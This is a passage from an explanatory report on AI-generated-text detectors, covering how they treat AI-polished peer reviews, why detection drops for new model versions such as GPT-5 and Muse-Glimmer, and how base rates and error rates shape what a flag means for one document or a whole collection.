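| Wholly generated text, with edited text left out | 98 of 100 (98%) | No human texts in the test |

The detector's 200 verdicts are the same in every row. The best threshold also depends on the definition of AI text. When Thai and colleagues tuned an older version of Pangram, the best threshold was 0.001 for separating human text from text with any AI involvement, and 0.998 for separating wholly generated text from everything else.

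Whether a detector treats AI-edited text more like human text or generated text also depends on the detector's design. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, from August 2026, compared a simple statistical classifier with EditLens. The simple classifier and one version of EditLens were about equally accurate at telling human text from wholly generated text, at 93.4% and 92.8%. The simple classifier could tell edited text from generated text (93.2%) much better than from human text (69.8%), while EditLens did better at telling it from human text (87.8%) than from generated text (65.8%).

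### Polished peer reviews

Many reviewers for scientific conferences use chatbots, so the conferences have had to define which uses are acceptable. Some ban AI from peer review, while others let reviewers use it to polish their wording if the judgments are their own. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested whether detectors could enforce such rules.

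They started with 3,499 human reviews from 2017 or earlier and asked models to improve the grammar, flow and clarity without changing the content. They discarded any version more than 25% longer than the original. On the harder part of their collection, which used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three open models, the detectors labeled the polished reviews as follows:

| Detector, early 2026 | "AI" | "Mixed" | "Human" |
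|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.0 | 3.1% | 22.2% | 74.7% |
| GPTZero | 3.4% | 86.1% | 10.5% |

If only "AI" verdicts count, Pangram and GPTZero look almost identical. If "mixed" verdicts count too, Pangram detects 25.3% of polished reviews and GPTZero detects 89.5%. A conference that bans all AI use would prefer GPTZero on this evidence, although GPTZero labeled 1% of the untouched human reviews "AI" and Pangram labeled none. A conference that allows polishing could ignore the mixed labels, but it would still wrongly accuse about three in 100 reviewers who had followed the rules, with either detector. Saha and colleagues conclude that polishing-only policies are unenforceable for now, which is right if the organizers act on the label alone.

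An honest reviewer's risk of being flagged also depends on the tool used for polishing. Pangram labeled 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 as "AI", but 5.5% of those polished by Qwen 3, an open model. GPTZero's rates for the same two models were 1.3% and 9.2%. When the researchers accepted every suggestion from Grammarly's proofreader on 100 reviews, Pangram labeled 89 human, 11 mixed and none AI. Trying to hide the polishing can increase the risk. After a humanizer rewrote one set of polished reviews, the share that GPTZero labeled "AI" rose from 3.0% to 65.6%.

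It is unclear whether human writing translated by software should count as AI-generated. The researchers had software translate English reviews into German, Chinese or Japanese and back, to imitate reviewers who write in their own language and then translate it. Pangram labeled at least 1% of the results fully AI-generated in every combination they tried. Pangram 3.0 officially counted translation as light assistance, but the model card for version 4.1 puts AI translations outside the detector's scope, according to Las Vergnas.

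Heavier use of AI produced far more "AI" verdicts, even when the opinions came from a person. In one condition, a model received the paper and the main points of a human review, about 160 words on average, and expanded those points into a review of about 680 words. Pangram labeled 92.6% of these reviews "AI" and 5.8% "mixed". Reviewers who ask a model to polish a review may also unintentionally get new criticisms if they attach the paper, set a generous word limit or forget to say that the content must stay the same. Pangram labeled around a fifth of such reviews "AI".

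Pangram made the widely reported claim that AI had fully generated 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. Saha and colleagues suspect that this figure includes many reviews with substantial human input. Polishing alone can't explain it, because even if every reviewer had used AI to polish their own draft, a 3% error rate on such reviews would produce only about 3% "AI" verdicts. Reviews that AI expanded from a person's notes could explain much more of the figure, since Pangram nearly always labels them "AI". The 21% is therefore better evidence of how many reviews contain AI-written prose than of how many reviewers left the judgment to AI.

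Newer versions may do better on light edits. According to eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*, Pangram reports that version 4 labeled 0.01% of AI-polished student writing as fully AI-generated, compared with 0.18% for version 3.3. The edits came from Grammarly, Apple Intelligence and Gemini, so this may have been an easier test than the one on peer reviews. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) describes a test on 81 essays which suggests that tools that report a percentage, such as Turnitin, may overstate minor AI use and understate heavier use.

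### Whose words and whose ideas

Most rules about AI depend less on wording than on what the writer asked the model to do. To test detectors against such rules, Dycke and colleagues built an editor that recorded every keystroke, prompt and AI suggestion while 99 people wrote essays and scientific texts, some alone and some with a model's help. After filtering, they had 362 texts and knew the origin of each word. They scored the same detectors on the same texts under several definitions of what the detectors should detect. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

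| What counts as AI | GPTZero | Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| A document with at least half its words from a model | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| A sentence with at least half its words from a model | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Such a sentence, if it contains a key idea or directly answers the prompt | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Such a sentence, unless the writer only asked for polishing | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The score in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because a program that labeled every document AI would get 0.74. The most informative comparison is between the second and last rows, which use the same sentences, except that the last row counts AI-polished sentences as human. The score drops partly because every flag on a polished sentence then becomes an error, but a school that allowed AI only for polishing would make the same kind of error if it relied on the detector. The detector analyzes only the finished sentence,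 which could have come from a request to fix the grammar or a request to write an argument.

The document-level false positive rates in this study, 11.5% for GPTZero and 15.5% for Pangram, can include cases where the detector was right. The researchers counted a document as human if a model had written less than half of it, but they counted a "mixed" verdict as AI. If a model had written 40% of an essay and a detector correctly called it mixed, that counted as a false positive. The rates therefore don't measure how often the detectors flag people who wrote without AI.

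In the reverse case, a person takes ideas from a model and writes them up alone. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (November 2026) tested Pangram 4.1 on such texts. Pangram correctly identified the prose as human in 96.0% of them, and it flagged 96.7% of texts whose ideas and prose both came from a model. A student who puts a chatbot's entire argument into their own words will therefore usually pass, and a reviewer who has a chatbot write up their own opinions will usually be flagged.

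## Why do detection rates differ between model families and versions?

A detector can catch nearly all the text from one language model and miss most of the text from another, even when both models did the same task. The best-supported explanation is that the detector's training data included text like the first model's but not like the second's. The gap can also arise because the detector's threshold is poorly placed, or because the second model follows the prompt more closely or writes more like a person.

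The most detailed evidence comes from *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, October 2026), which tested detectors on 23 model versions released between June 2023 and August 2026. OpenAI made 14 of them, Alibaba five and Meta four.

### The same abstracts, rewritten 23 times

Nakajima and Mizuno took 4,000 abstracts published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) between 2009 and 2018, with equal numbers from the health, life, physical and social sciences. Each of 23 model versions rewrote every abstract by reducing it to a list of key points, then expanding the list into a new abstract of no more than 250 words. Since every version received the same abstracts and prompts, neither can explain why a detector catches some versions more often than others.

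They then trained their own detectors, all built on the small language model RoBERTa, using the original abstracts of 3,164 papers and one AI rewrite of each. They tested the detectors on 791 other papers. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of a separate set of human abstracts.

They also converted curly quotation marks, long dashes and subscripts to the plain forms found in the human abstracts. This step changed 46% of the rewrites. Without it, a detector could have distinguished the two kinds of text by their typography.

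### Four ways to maintain a detector

A detector's developers can retrain it for every new model, or late, or never. Nakajima and Mizuno imitated these choices by changing only which versions supplied the AI texts for training:

| AI texts used for training | Situation | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites by the version being tested | The developers have full access to the new model | Median 99.9% |
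| Rewrites by that version and the vendor's earlier ones | The developers retrain as soon as the model comes out | Median 99.3% |
| Rewrites by the vendor's earlier versions only | The model's text arrives before the developers retrain | Median 95.4% for 18 of 20 versions, but 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer |
| Rewrites by the vendor's first version in the study | The developers never update the detector | From at most 0.6% for GPT-5 and later OpenAI versions to 86% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 |

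The third row shows the usual situation after a release, when a detector has not been trained on the new version. It covers only 20 versions because each vendor's first version has no predecessor in the study. For 18 of them, the detection rate was at least 85.5%, with the lowest rate for GPT-5.1. For the other two, detection fell abruptly. A detector trained on Meta's earlier models caught 99.2% of the rewrites by Llama 4 Maverick. Even with Llama 4 added to its training data, it caught only 3.8% of the rewrites by the next Meta version in the study, Muse-Glimmer. That model, from August 2026, is the first in Meta's Muse family that anyone can download.

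A new architecture doesn't reliably cause such a failure. Llama 4 and Qwen3 both had new architectures, but detectors trained on their predecessors caught 99.2% of Llama 4's rewrites and 94.7% of Qwen3's. A detector's age is also a poor predictor of failure. The detector trained only on Qwen2.5, a model from September 2024, still worked fairly well on a model released almost two years later, while the one trained only on GPT-4 was useless for GPT-5 and everything after it.

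The two failures are not specific to RoBERTa or to the two-step prompt. A much simpler detector that only compares word frequencies caught 4.4% of GPT-5's rewrites and 1.8% of Muse-Glimmer's when trained on earlier versions. In a smaller test with two other prompts, which asked the models to rewrite an abstract in academic language or to improve its clarity, detectors trained on earlier versions caught no more than about 15% of either model's text.

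### Which detectors recognize which models

Nakajima and Mizuno next trained one detector on each version and tested it on all 23, which gives 529 combinations. Some of the most telling results are:

| Detector trained on | Tested on | Rewrites caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | Llama 3.3 | 99.5% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Sol or Terra | GPT-4 | At most 0.2% |

The company that made a model is a poor guide to whether a detector will recognize its text. A detector trained on GPT-4o recognizes Llama 3.3, a rival company's model from the same month, almost perfectly. A detector trained on GPT-4 flags text from GPT-5.4, which the same company released nearly three years later, less often than the 1% of human writing it flags.

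The GPT-5.6 detectors failed on GPT-4, so developers can't simply replace old training texts with new ones. The study has 104 pairs of versions from the same vendor with different release dates. In 47 of them, a detector trained only on the earlier version missed most of the later version's rewrites, and in 41, a detector trained only on the later version missed most of the earlier version's. A journal that checks its archive, or receives manuscripts from people who still use an old model, needs a detector that covers both old and new versions.

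### Earlier work on unfamiliar models

Researchers have known for years that detectors can fail on models missing from their training data. In *Which LLMs are Difficult to Detect?*, Thorat and Yang (2024) had eight models rewrite student essays and trained a separate detector on each model's output. The detector trained on Llama 2 70B had an AUROC of 0.59 on essays by GPT-4o, only slightly better than chance, but the detector trained on GPT-4o had an AUROC of 0.98 on essays by Llama 2 70B. Transfer between two models can therefore work well in one direction and fail in the other.

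Yu and colleagues designed EvoBench, a benchmark published in 2025, to follow models through successive updates. It covers four dated releases of GPT-4 and several generations of Claude, among other versions, according to *WaveDetect* (2026). Its human texts come from five sources, including news, peer reviews and medical questions, according to *SPADE* (2026). But EvoBench's detectors are trained only once, on the earliest version in each family, so the benchmark resembles the last row of the table of maintenance choices. It can show that an old detector has lost accuracy, but not whether regular retraining would have prevented the loss.

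*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) also recommends continued testing as new models appear, because its detectors relied on very different features in different datasets. Good results on one dataset were therefore a poor guide to results on another.

Nakajima and Mizuno left out Claude, citing Anthropic's requirements and their intended use of the output. David's thesis, *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026), includes four Claude models, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 4 Sonnet, and four OpenAI models. It finds that detectors transfer unevenly between model generations. However, its newest Claude model dates from May 2025, and its texts are responses to titles, summaries and story prompts, not rewrites of existing text.

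Thorat and Yang reported only AUROCs. A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch almost nothing at a low false positive rate, as David also found. Thorat and Yang's results therefore probably make transfer look better than it would be for a school or journal.

David concludes that Binoculars, the detector that compares two language models' predictions, fails on newer models. Nakajima and Mizuno's results mostly agree. At a 1% false positive rate, Binoculars caught 26.5% of the rewrites by Qwen2.5 but 0.6% of those by Qwen3.5, and 30.3% of those by Llama 4 Maverick but 0.5% of those by Muse-Glimmer. But it caught just 0.1% of those by GPT-4, the oldest model in the study. Binoculars' scoring models date from 2023 and are about as old as GPT-4, so their age can't be the only reason it misses so much.

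### Vocabulary divergence

Nakajima and Mizuno suspected that a detector trained on one model's text also detects another's if both models tend to use the same words. They calculated how often each word occurred in each model version's rewrites. Since every version had rewritten the same abstracts, differences in word frequency came from the models, not the subject matter.

The *vocabulary divergence* between two versions is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their word frequencies. If P and Q are the two sets of frequencies and M is their average, then

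JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

Here D(P‖M) is the sum, over all words *w*, of

P(w) × log₂(P(w) ÷ M(w))

Each term compares how often a model uses a word with the average for the two models. The result is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the models have no words in common.

Suppose two models use only two words. The first uses "show" 80% of the time and "demonstrate" 20% of the time, and the second does the reverse. Each word's average frequency across the two models is 50%. For the first model, D(P‖M) is 0.8 × log₂ 1.6 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.4, or about 0.28. The second model gives the same value by symmetry, so the vocabulary divergence is also about 0.28. If both models used "show" 80% of the time, the divergence would be 0.

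Nakajima and Mizuno compared vocabulary divergence with detection rates across all 253 pairs of the 23 versions, averaging each pair's detection rates over the two directions of transfer. Pairs whose vocabularies differed more tended to have lower average detection rates. The rank correlation was −0.85, where −1 would mean that this pattern held without exception and 0 would mean no overall relationship.

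The correlation was −0.92 for versions from the same vendor and −0.74 for versions from different vendors. It was still −0.79 after an adjustment for the time between releases, so that time alone doesn't explain it. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, the two versions that detectors trained on earlier versions had failed to catch, were also the two whose vocabulary differed most from that of their nearest predecessor.

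This is strong evidence that word choice correlates with whatever the detectors learn, but it doesn't prove that word choice causes the failures, because models that choose different words may also build sentences differently. Vocabulary divergence also can't explain one-way transfer like that between GPT-4o and Llama 2, because the divergence between two models is the same in both directions. And it measures how much two models differ from each other, not how much either differs from human writing.

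A vendor could still get an early warning, before retraining a detector, by asking a new model for a few thousand rewrites and comparing their vocabulary with that of the models already in the training data. Nakajima and Mizuno propose this use but have not tested it on future releases, and they do not say how large a difference would mean a detector needs retraining.

### One detector for everything, or 23 side by side

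Suppose an institution has collected rewrites by all 23 versions. It could train a single *pooled* detector on a mixture of them, or run 23 specialized detectors and flag an abstract if any of them does. Nakajima and Mizuno tried both, and tested the specialized detectors with two ways of setting the threshold:

| Method | Human abstracts flagged | Median detection rate | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
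|---|---|---|---|
| 23 detectors, each allowed 1% false positives | 11.9% | 100.0% | 1.4% |
| 23 detectors, allowed 1% false positives together | 1.1% | 99.3% | 16.4% |
| One pooled detector | 0.8% | 97.2% | 33.8% |

With separate thresholds, the 23 detectors together wrongly flag about one human abstract in eight. If their errors were independent, a 1% false positive rate for each detector would give a combined rate of 1 − 0.99²³, or about 21%. The actual rate is lower because the detectors flag some of the same abstracts.

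An institution can avoid most of these false positives by setting one threshold for the whole group. Nakajima and Mizuno converted each detector's score into a percentile among human abstracts, took the highest of the 23 percentiles, and set the threshold so that about 1% of human abstracts exceeded it. The group then had a higher median detection rate than the pooled detector at almost the same false positive rate, but it still missed one in six of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

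The pooled detector missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites even though its training data included some, possibly because there were so few. It was trained on one AI rewrite of each of 3,164 papers, spread across 23 versions, so only about 138 were by Muse-Glimmer. The detector whose AI examples all came from Muse-Glimmer had 3,164 of them and missed 2.6%.

But the pooled detector still missed an average of 37.9% when it was trained on all of the roughly 73,000 available rewrites. The miss rate ranged from 10.7% to 74.7% depending on how the papers were split between training and testing, and some of the detectors trained this way missed most of the text from models in their training data. This instability suggests that the small network or its training settings were partly responsible for the misses. A commercial detector with billions of parameters might handle a broad mixture better.

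Training on text from other vendors' models can sometimes help a detector catch a new model. A pooled detector trained on the other 22 versions caught 42.5% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, compared with 3.8% for a detector trained only on Meta's earlier models. For GPT-5, adding other vendors' earlier models barely changed the detection rate, which was 26.7% with them and 26.6% without.

### Pangram on the same rewrites

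Nakajima and Mizuno also tested a commercial detector, Pangram 3.3.2, on 5,000 of the human abstracts and 400 rewrites by each version. Pangram wrongly flagged one human abstract, so its false positive rate on such text is probably no higher than about 0.1%. However, the abstracts are all published, so Pangram's developers may have trained it on some of them.

Across all 23 versions, Pangram missed an average of about a third of the rewrites, ranging from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. A rewrite counted as missed only if Pangram labeled it fully human, so a label of AI-assisted counted as a detection.

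GPT-5 was one of the two models that defeated detectors trained on earlier versions, yet it was the easiest for Pangram to detect, probably because of Pangram's training data. In their June 2026 study of Pangram 3.3.2, Masrour and colleagues drew texts by GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 from a held-out part of Pangram's training collection. That version can't have been trained on text from Muse-Glimmer, which came out two months after the study. Across the 23 model versions, the miss rate had no significant relationship with release date, as one would expect if detection depended on which models the training data resembled.

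The miss rate also depended on the subject:

| Field of the original abstract | Papers | Rewrites Pangram missed |
|---|---|---|
| Health sciences | 40 | 45.2% |
| Life sciences | 85 | 33.4% |
| Physical sciences | 185 | 31.4% |
| Social sciences | 90 | 26.5% |

The health sciences figure is the least certain because it comes from only 40 papers, each rewritten 23 times. Nakajima and Mizuno don't establish why the fields differ. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a medical journal would miss more AI text than a social-science journal using the same detector, even if authors at both journals used the same models in the same way.

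All these results come from English abstracts in one journal, and from models that rewrote an existing abstract. They don't show how well Pangram performs on essays, or on abstracts that a model wrote from a short prompt. The study also omits Gemini models and the smaller versions that companies release alongside their main models, such as GPT-4o mini.

#### Whether newer versions do better

Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on September 30, 2026, soon after Nakajima and Mizuno finished testing it. Nobody appears to have published a test of version 4 or 4.1 on the same rewrites, so it is unknown whether the current product still misses most of those written by Muse-Glimmer.

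Pangram's own figures suggest a large general improvement between versions 3 and 4 of its detector. According to eesel AI, version 4 missed 0.34% of about 520,000 English AI texts from 26 models, compared with 1.99% for version 3. If each model supplied the same number of texts, version 4 missed at most about 9% of any one model's texts, because a 9% miss rate on a single model would account for the whole 0.34% average. But Pangram's technical report on version 4 dates from July 2026, the month before Muse-Glimmer came out.

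Outside tests of Pangram 4 cover only a few of the 23 model versions. *SnapJudge* tested it on passages of mathematical papers written by five models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1. Pangram 4 caught more of these passages than version 3.3.2 did, but they are very different from PNAS abstracts.

### Separating the causes of a gap

When a detector catches 95% of one model family's text and 60% of another's, the difference can come from the detector's training data or threshold, how the models respond to the prompt, or a real difference in how closely their text resembles human writing. These causes can act together, so a tester who wants to isolate one has to change it and hold the others fixed. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) applies this principle to training by taking detectors trained on text from one prompt, one model and one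 dataset, then testing them while changing only one of the three.

#### Training coverage

The clearest test of training coverage is to add a model's text to the training data and change nothing else. Nakajima and Mizuno did nearly this. A detector trained on Meta's earlier versions caught 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. A second detector, with the same design, amount of training data and false positive limit, caught 97.4% when its AI training texts came from Muse-Glimmer. For GPT-5, the rate rose from 26.6% to 100%.

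The loss is much smaller if the remaining training data contains something similar. *SnapJudge* trained detectors on 14 of its 15 models and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for four recent models. Its detector for images of pages caught 81.2% of the left-out models' proofs, compared with 88.0% when trained on all 15. The detector that analyzed LaTeX source lost more, 11 percentage points. *SnapJudge* suggests that this detector may have partly learned each model's formatting habits, such as which symbols it puts around a formula. Those habits disappear when the page is typeset.

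Updates to commercial products are weaker evidence. Pangram, for example, released version 3.3 to catch more text from the newest models. But a new version can change both its thresholds and its training data, and only the company can test the two changes separately.

#### Threshold

A tester can measure the threshold's effect by changing only the threshold and keeping the detector and texts the same. In the 2025 Chicago study, changing the threshold removed almost all of the gap between Originality.ai's detection rates for Claude and Gemini.

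Resetting the detection threshold helps some versions of a detector more than others. In the *SnapJudge* test, it recovered most of the AI-written proofs that Pangram 4 had missed, but raised version 3.3.2's detection rate only from 13.4% to 36.8%. Most of the older version's misses therefore happened because it couldn't distinguish those proofs from human-written ones.

In the PNAS experiment, detectors trained on earlier versions caught 26.6% of GPT-5 text when false positives were limited to 1%, and 57.9% when the limit was raised to 5%. For Muse-Glimmer, the detection rate rose from 3.8% to 14.0%. The strict threshold therefore explains some of the failure on GPT-5 but little of the failure on Muse-Glimmer. Nakajima and Mizuno didn't repeat this check with Pangram, because they used its labels instead of its scores. Since Pangram flagged only 0.02% of human abstracts, a looser threshold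 might have caught many more of the rewrites while still flagging few human abstracts.

#### Response to the prompt

When told to write like a scientist, one model may imitate one closely while another drifts back to its usual style. To check whether this contributes to the difference in their detection rates, a tester can give both models a different prompt and see whether the difference changes.

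The Epoch AI test on imitation compared three model families using plain prompts and prompts that asked for imitation. Pangram missed none of the plain-prompt passages, so there was no gap between families. With imitations, it missed 20 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 99 passages and five each for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. For the detectors tested, Gemini's writing was harder to detect than the others' only under the imitation instruction, so the imitation results alone don't show that it is harder to detect in general.

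Models given the same prompt, as in Nakajima and Mizuno's study, can still change a text by different amounts. The study measured how similar in meaning each rewritten abstract was to its original, on a scale where unrelated abstracts average about 0.1. Muse-Glimmer and Qwen2.5 stayed closest to the originals, at 0.946, and GPT-5 was the least similar, at 0.899. Of the 23 models, Muse-Glimmer was the hardest for Pangram to detect and GPT-5 the easiest. Pangram is trained to predict how much a model has changed a human text, so a more faithful rewrite could get a lower score for that reason alone. But the differences in similarity are small, and two models are too few to establish a pattern.

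#### Distance from human writing

A model's text could also be harder to detect because it is closer to what people write. This cause is the most difficult to isolate because a tester first has to rule out the others, using detectors trained equally well on every model and thresholds that allow the same share of false positives. Any remaining gap could then reflect how closely each model's text resembles human writing.

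The PNAS experiment comes close to these conditions when each detector is tested on the version it was trained on, and detection rates then ranged only from 97.4% to 100%. For these rewrites, at least, all 23 versions left traces that a small network could learn, and differences in human-likeness might explain only some of the remaining gap of 2.6 percentage points.

Detection rates varied much more when the prompt asked only for better clarity and coherence. Detectors trained on the tested version caught between 36.6% and 99.3% of these rewrites, depending on the version. Some versions may write more like scientists, while others may have changed less of the original text, leaving less AI writing to detect. These detectors were also trained on only about 400 papers, and with so few, even the detectors for the two-step rewrites had caught as little as 74.3% of one version's text.

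Thorat and Yang faced a similar ambiguity in 2024. They found that essays by OpenAI's models were closer to human essays in the complexity of their vocabulary, and suggested that this made them harder to detect. But their prompt told the models to imitate the student's word habits, and they note that OpenAI's models may have borrowed more of the student's words. Also, only detectors trained on other companies' models had trouble detecting the essays. The detector trained on GPT-4o had an AUROC of 1.000 on GPT-4o's essays, so it scored all or nearly all of them higher than the human essays.

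## What does a flag say about one document, or about a whole collection?

A detection rate is the chance that a detector flags a text that a language model wrote. A teacher with a flagged essay needs the reverse, the chance that a model wrote a text that the detector flagged. The two can differ greatly, depending on the *base rate*, the share of AI texts among all the texts that the teacher checks.

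### From a flag to a probability

Suppose a detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and someone runs it on 10,000 texts:

| | A tenth of the texts are AI | A hundredth are AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI texts | 1,000 | 100 |
| AI texts flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Human texts flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Chance that a flagged text is AI | 900 of 990 (91%) | 90 of 189 (48%) |
| Chance that an unflagged text is AI | 100 of 9,010 (1.1%) | 10 of 9,811 (0.1%) |

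The detector is the same in both columns, but in the second a flag is wrong slightly more often than it is right. The general formula is Bayes' rule. If π is the base rate, D the detection rate and F the false positive rate, then

P(AI, given a flag) = πD ÷ (πD + (1 − π)F)

The rule is easier to use with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a text is AI-written by D ÷ F, which is 90 here, so odds of 1 to 9 become 10 to 1, and odds of 1 to 99 become 10 to 11.

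When AI text is rare, the false positive rate matters far more than the detection rate. In the second column, a perfect detection rate would raise the 48% only to 50%, while a false positive rate of 0.1% would raise it to 90%. A false positive rate of 0.01%, which the best detectors have achieved on some kinds of human text, would raise it to 99%. The 99% applies to a particular essay only if the detector flags human writing of that kind just as rarely.

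Even if a vendor has calibrated its detector's percentage score, the chance that a text with a given score is AI still depends on how common AI texts are in the collection. Suppose the vendor used equal numbers of human and AI texts, and 90% of the texts that scored 90% were AI. A score of 90% then multiplies the odds that a text is AI by nine. In a collection where 1% of the texts are AI, only about 8% of the texts with that score would be AI. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) warns that confusing questions about a text with questions about its writer "can turn statistical resemblance into an accusation about a person".

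The base rate also depends on how texts are chosen for checking. A teacher who checks only suspicious essays probably starts with a higher base rate than one who checks the whole class. But if the teacher suspected those essays because of their smooth, formulaic prose, the detector may be responding to the same trait, and the teacher would be counting the same evidence twice.

### When two detectors agree

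A second detector may make the same mistakes as the first. In the example with 100 AI texts, a second detector with the same error rates would also flag 81 of the 90 AI texts that the first flagged correctly. If its errors were independent of the first detector's, it would also flag about one of the 99 human texts that the first flagged wrongly, so about 99% of the texts flagged by both would be AI-written. But if it responded to the same features as the first and flagged half of those human texts, only 62% of the texts flagged by both would be AI-written.

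Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors side by side and found that they often made the same mistakes. On average, about two detectors flagged each wrongly flagged abstract, compared with the 1.1 expected if their errors had been independent. The detectors shared a design and were trained on the same human-written texts, so overlap was likely.

Detectors with different designs can do better. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* uses Binoculars and an open model from Pangram to estimate the share of AI pages. Their errors on human text were independent, but their misses on AI text had a correlation of 0.27 on the RAID benchmark. If each detector misses 10% of AI texts, both would miss 3.4% with that correlation, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. For this pair, agreement that a text is AI is therefore about as strong as agreement between independent detectors, but agreement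 that it is human is weaker evidence. The researchers left out the commercial Pangram 4 because its misses overlapped much more with those of Pangram's open model, so including both would have counted the same evidence twice.

Two flags on the same writer's work may not be independent either. OIA's *AI and academic misconduct*, a case summary from the student-complaints ombudsman for England and Wales, describes a student whose university had already cleared them once after its software flagged an essay. When the software flagged another, the student argued that it was biased against their writing style. If it was, the second flag added little evidence of AI use. The ombudsman upheld the complaint, although it accepted that the university's panel had examined the essay and not just the software's report.

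### Estimating the share of AI text in a collection

A researcher can estimate how much of a collection is AI without knowing which flags are correct. The flagged share, f, consists of correct flags on AI texts and false flags on human ones:

f = πD + (1 − π)F

Solving for the true share gives

π = (f − F) ÷ (D − F)

In the first column of the table above, the detector flagged 9.9% of the texts, and (9.9 − 1) ÷ (90 − 1) gives the true share, 10%. In the second column it flagged 1.89%, and the same formula gives 1%. The uncorrected 9.9% is almost right because the 90 false flags nearly offset the 100 missed texts, but the uncorrected 1.89% is almost double the true share.

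The correction needs error rates that apply to the collection itself. A researcher can measure the false positive rate on similar texts written before ChatGPT. The detection rate is harder to measure because it depends on which models the writers used and how they used them. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* could not estimate it because it had no record of which applicants had used AI. If false positives are negligible, the flagged share is still a lower bound on the share of AI texts, because the detector's only errors are AI texts it missed.

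### How a new model can fake a trend

Suppose 10% of the texts in a collection are AI every year. Then the writers who use AI switch to a new model, and the detector catches 20% of its texts instead of 90%. A researcher who still assumes 90% would get these estimates:

| Situation | True AI share | Actual detection rate | Flagged share | Estimated AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the old model | 10% | 90% | 9.9% | 10.0% |
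| Half of the AI texts come from the new model | 10% | 55% | 6.4% | 6.1% |
| All of them come from the new model | 10% | 20% | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| The same, but AI use has doubled | 20% | 20% | 4.8% | 4.3% |

Only the model changes across the first three rows, but the estimate falls steadily, as if people were using AI less. In the last row, AI use is twice what it was in the first, yet the estimate is less than half as high. A drop of this size is realistic, because Pangram's detection rates for GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed by about that much.

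With the correct detection rate, the estimate would be right on average but still unreliable, because it is sensitive to the false positive rate. If the detection rate is 20% and 2.9% of documents are flagged, the formula gives 10% with a false positive rate of 1%, but 5% with a false positive rate of 2%.

An update to the detector can have the opposite effect. When the vendor retrains it on the new model, the share of texts flagged can rise suddenly even if AI use hasn't changed. Researchers can rule this out by running one version of the detector on every year's texts. That version may still catch some new models less often than others, which researchers can check only by testing it on known samples from each model.

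### AI text in American newspapers

For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June 15 and September 15, 2025. Pangram 2.0 labeled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, for a total of 9.1%. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, is a co-author of the paper.

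Pangram flagged five of 5,029 opinion pieces published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* before December 2022, a false positive rate of 0.1%. If the same rate applies to the newer articles, false positives barely affect the estimate. But most of the newer articles came from small local papers, where the rate could be different. Misses could matter more. The corrected share would be 10% if Pangram detects 90% of AI-written articles, and about 13% if it detects 70%.

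The detector flagged 9.3% of articles at newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. It flagged 31% of articles in languages other than English and 8% of those in English. The language gap could arise because the detector handles other languages badly, so Russell and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles into 12 languages. Translation more often changed the verdict from AI to human than from human to AI, so machine translation of human articles probably doesn't explain the gap.

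Fact-checking provides further evidence that doesn't depend on a detector. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that Pangram had labeled AI and 100 that it had labeled human. They found at least one made-up claim in 41 of the AI-labeled articles and in five of the human-labeled ones. The labels must be separating two quite different groups of articles, even if some individual labels are wrong.

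#### The check with GPTZero

Russell and colleagues also ran GPTZero on 1,000 of the articles, half of which Pangram had called human and half AI. They counted GPTZero's mixed verdicts as AI:

| | GPTZero: human | GPTZero: AI or mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram: human | 490 | 10 |
| Pangram: AI | 108 | 392 |

Pangram and GPTZero agreed on 882 articles, or 88.2%. Most of the rest were articles that Pangram labeled AI and GPTZero labeled human. Russell and colleagues suspect that the two products treat mixed text differently. That can't be the whole explanation, because a mixed verdict from GPTZero would have counted as agreement.

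If all 108 were Pangram's mistakes, its false positive rate on these newspapers would be above 1%, more than ten times its rate on the old opinion pieces. At the rate for the opinion pieces, only about nine of the 500 AI labels would be wrong. GPTZero therefore probably missed most of the 108, perhaps because it is designed to label text as human when the result is uncertain.

The 88.2% describes a sample that is half AI by Pangram's count, while the full collection is mostly human. Per 100,000 articles in the full collection, Pangram labeled about 90,900 human and 5,200 AI. These counts leave out the articles it labeled mixed, which were not in the sample. If GPTZero disagreed with each label as often as it did in the sample, it would flag about 1,800 of the articles labeled human and 4,100 of those labeled AI. Its total of 5,900 would be fairly close to Pangram's 5,200, but nearly a third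 of the articles it flagged would be ones Pangram labeled human. Two detectors can give similar estimates for a collection and still disagree about many of the individual articles.

### Sources cited by AI search

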